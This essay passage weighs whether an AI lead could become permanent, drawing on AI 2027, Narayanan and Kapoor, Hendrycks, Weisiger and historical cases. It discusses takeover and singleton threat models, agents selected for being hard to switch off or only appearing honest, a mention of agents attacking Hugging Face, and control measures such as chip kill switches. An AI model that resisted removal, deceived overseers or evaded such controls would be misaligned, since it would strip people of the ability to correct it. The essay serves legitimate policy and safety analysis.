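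The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, disputes how fixed such limits are. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it points out that teenagers learn to drive with a few months of irregular practice. An AI system that learned as much from each hour of experience would need far less time on the road. This is a good argument about learning, but faster learning wouldn't shorten a clinical trial in which doctors must wait a year to see whether patients recover.

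### Which cases reach the history books

Peoples destroyed by invaders left few accounts of how they tried to recover, while victories like Adwa became famous. A list of well-known cases can therefore make advantages look more temporary than they were.

Suppose that 100 peoples faced a much better-armed invader, and 20 of them eventually drove it out. Historians have good records of 18 of these recoveries, but of only 24 of the 80 permanent defeats. Someone who studied the 42 recorded cases would conclude that 43% of such peoples recovered, although the true figure was 20%.

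The Guanches of Tenerife briefly reversed the Spaniards' advantage. They destroyed most of a Spanish army at Acentejo in 1494, but the Spaniards returned and conquered the island by 1496. Historians know about the fighting mainly from Spanish accounts. Similarly, the usual estimate of how the Dzungars died comes from a historian of the empire that killed them.

There is also a bias in the other direction. Short leads are often missing from the record, since people write books about the Mongol empire but few about a radio frequency that worked for three weeks. This makes the typical lead look longer than it was. The two biases do not cancel out, because missing short leads mostly distort estimates of how long a new lead will last, while missing destroyed peoples distort estimates of whether the losing side recovers.

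Researchers could reduce both problems by choosing cases before knowing how they ended, for example by following every major weapon a country introduced between 1850 and 1950. This would not help with the most extreme outcome, in which all of humanity permanently loses control. If that had ever happened, no human historian could have written about it, so its absence from the historical record is not reassuring.

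### Can a lead become permanent?

People who expect a permanent lead think AI changes the process that used to let rivals catch up. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. If AI systems take over AI research, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. A rival would then have much less time to copy or counter the leader's technology than the three years Germany had to answer HMS Dreadnought.

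AI agents' lead could last if it produced what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Rivals would have to prepare before they could copy, counter or outproduce the decision-maker, and it could stop those preparations. Past empires never had this much control. The Qing, for example, could eliminate the Dzungars as a rival but could not do the same to the European powers.

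Hendrycks reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a single leader. He argues that natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI agents can meet all three conditions, since companies use many versions, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever works. Traits that help agents spread, including being hard to switch off, should then become more common.

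Suppose a company has equal numbers of two kinds of agent, which do their work equally well. One kind is easy to remove, and the other is so entangled with daily operations that removing it is a nuisance. Each year the company removes half of the first kind and a tenth of the second, and fills the gaps with copies of the agents that remain. After five years, about 95% of its agents are hard to remove, even though none of them planned this or resisted anyone.

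The best reply to Aschenbrenner and Bostrom is that superior intelligence doesn't guarantee victory. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that enemies in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany's brilliant plan against France in 1940 could have ended with the German army surrounded if the Allies had reacted sooner. Even the best plan a superhuman planner could have found would have been a gamble. Clever software also can't reliably reach a computer with no network connection, and nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on the countries that have them.

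Weisiger is probably right about the first years of such a contest. His argument is weaker when the leader keeps improving, because defences that hold against today's systems might fail against later ones. He also writes about states with armies and borders, whereas a company's overseers usually have neither an independent force nor a secure place to retreat to.

Experience so far is some evidence against a runaway lead. Amadori and colleagues cite a prediction from an Anthropic pitch deck that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. In May 2026, open models were still only about four months behind the best closed ones. This does not refute Aschenbrenner, who expects the gap to widen only after AI takes over most of the research.

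One reply to Hendrycks is that people do the selecting. Dog breeders have produced animals much friendlier to people than wolves, and companies could likewise choose agents that are easy to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the safer developers of self-driving cars have also been the more successful ones. Waymo was cautious and did well, while the less careful Cruise and Uber programmes failed. But customers can see when a car crashes. Hendrycks worries about agents that only appear useful or honest, and people can end up selecting these too if buyers can't tell the difference.

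### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to take decades to absorb AI's advantages, as they did with electricity. They think what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, which people have always gained by using tools. They therefore think AI should be compared with people who use AI, rather than with unaided people, and they doubt that AI alone will be meaningfully more capable than people who use it.

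Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people are slow, but think this rarely matters. When a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole. Approving every action is one form of oversight, and usually a bad one. Overseers can also audit agents, limit their access, make their actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI in these ways.

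New technology also takes time to spread, because organisations have to change before they can use it well. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned them around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by the same two researchers published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes an advantage that people have already adapted to. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. The transition was rough, and at one point 15-year-olds brought down major websites, but attackers gained no lasting advantage. Defenders ended up benefiting, partly because they had better access to their own systems.

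Weisiger's essay supports this view for war. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army that fights with AI would constantly need new machines, and factory output would limit how much it gained from its speed. He adds that AI could strengthen defenders as well as attackers. Even a decisive victory might not bring political control, since people who suspected that the victor's messages were AI propaganda could resist more stubbornly.

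The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any formal decision by their hospitals. That figure does not measure how much doctors rely on the answers. The group's stronger point is that AI could become dangerous even if only a few organisations adopt it quickly, above all AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

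Developments at AI companies since then fit this reply. OpenAI's researchers nearly doubled their use of agents between September and October 2026, so slow adoption no longer limits use there. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need a wide market either. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write in the later essay that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption.

*AI Futures* and its opponents also disagree about how long control methods will work. The AI Futures Project considers auditing and monitoring valuable while AI is close to human level, mainly because they allow time to find something better. It compares later systems to a hostile intelligence service, against which a good password offers little protection. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with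 earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions could help settle the matter, but the second is hard to test. They do not count experiments in which people give £20 to charity, since people often do that anyway, and no ethics committee would let researchers talk volunteers into something seriously harmful. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and AI 2027.

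### Chips, sabotage and comparable AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think the outcome depends on what rivals and overseers do. They agree that sole possession of superintelligence could bring lasting dominance, but doubt that other states would let anyone get that far. A rival could spy on a dangerous project, corrupt its training, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

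Defending against such sabotage would be difficult. Building data centres underground could take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Underground sites would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees, and rivals could attack during construction. A state that expected sabotage to stop its project would have less reason to race for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope states would use the time to agree on inspections.

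Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to treat advanced chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would register who owned each chip. A chip could estimate its location from signal delays, connect only to approved chips, and stop working unless it regularly received coded permission. Controlling chips is promising because computing power accounts for much of AI's progress. They cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power behind a model and its benchmark results.

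Narayanan and Kapoor object that AI has no real equivalent of uranium. The main techniques are public, and rival states can match the best models within months. Export controls might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months, and a cheaper training method could make the controls useless. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend the time and money on protecting hospitals, schools and power grids, which helps wherever an attack comes from.

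Inspections would be difficult too. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how American inspectors measured neutrons from Soviet warheads to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can reveal what an AI system will do. Private companies also lead AI development, and the technology can change while diplomats are still negotiating.

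These objections are strong when the aim is to keep an ability from spreading around the world. A stolen model can run on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it, so controls on large purchases may come too late. The objections are weaker when the aim is to stop a particular agent, because a running agent needs working chips. An overseer who can withdraw the chips' permission to operate doesn't have to understand the agent or outthink it.

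Such a switch would be useful only if somebody noticed the problem and was willing to act. Comparable AI could help people notice the problem, provided that it did not share the agent's blind spots. Their willingness to act depends on how disruptive switching off has become. A government that could disable every AI chip in its hospitals would face the same decision as the managers with the faulty drug-ordering agent, but it would have to close many more wards.
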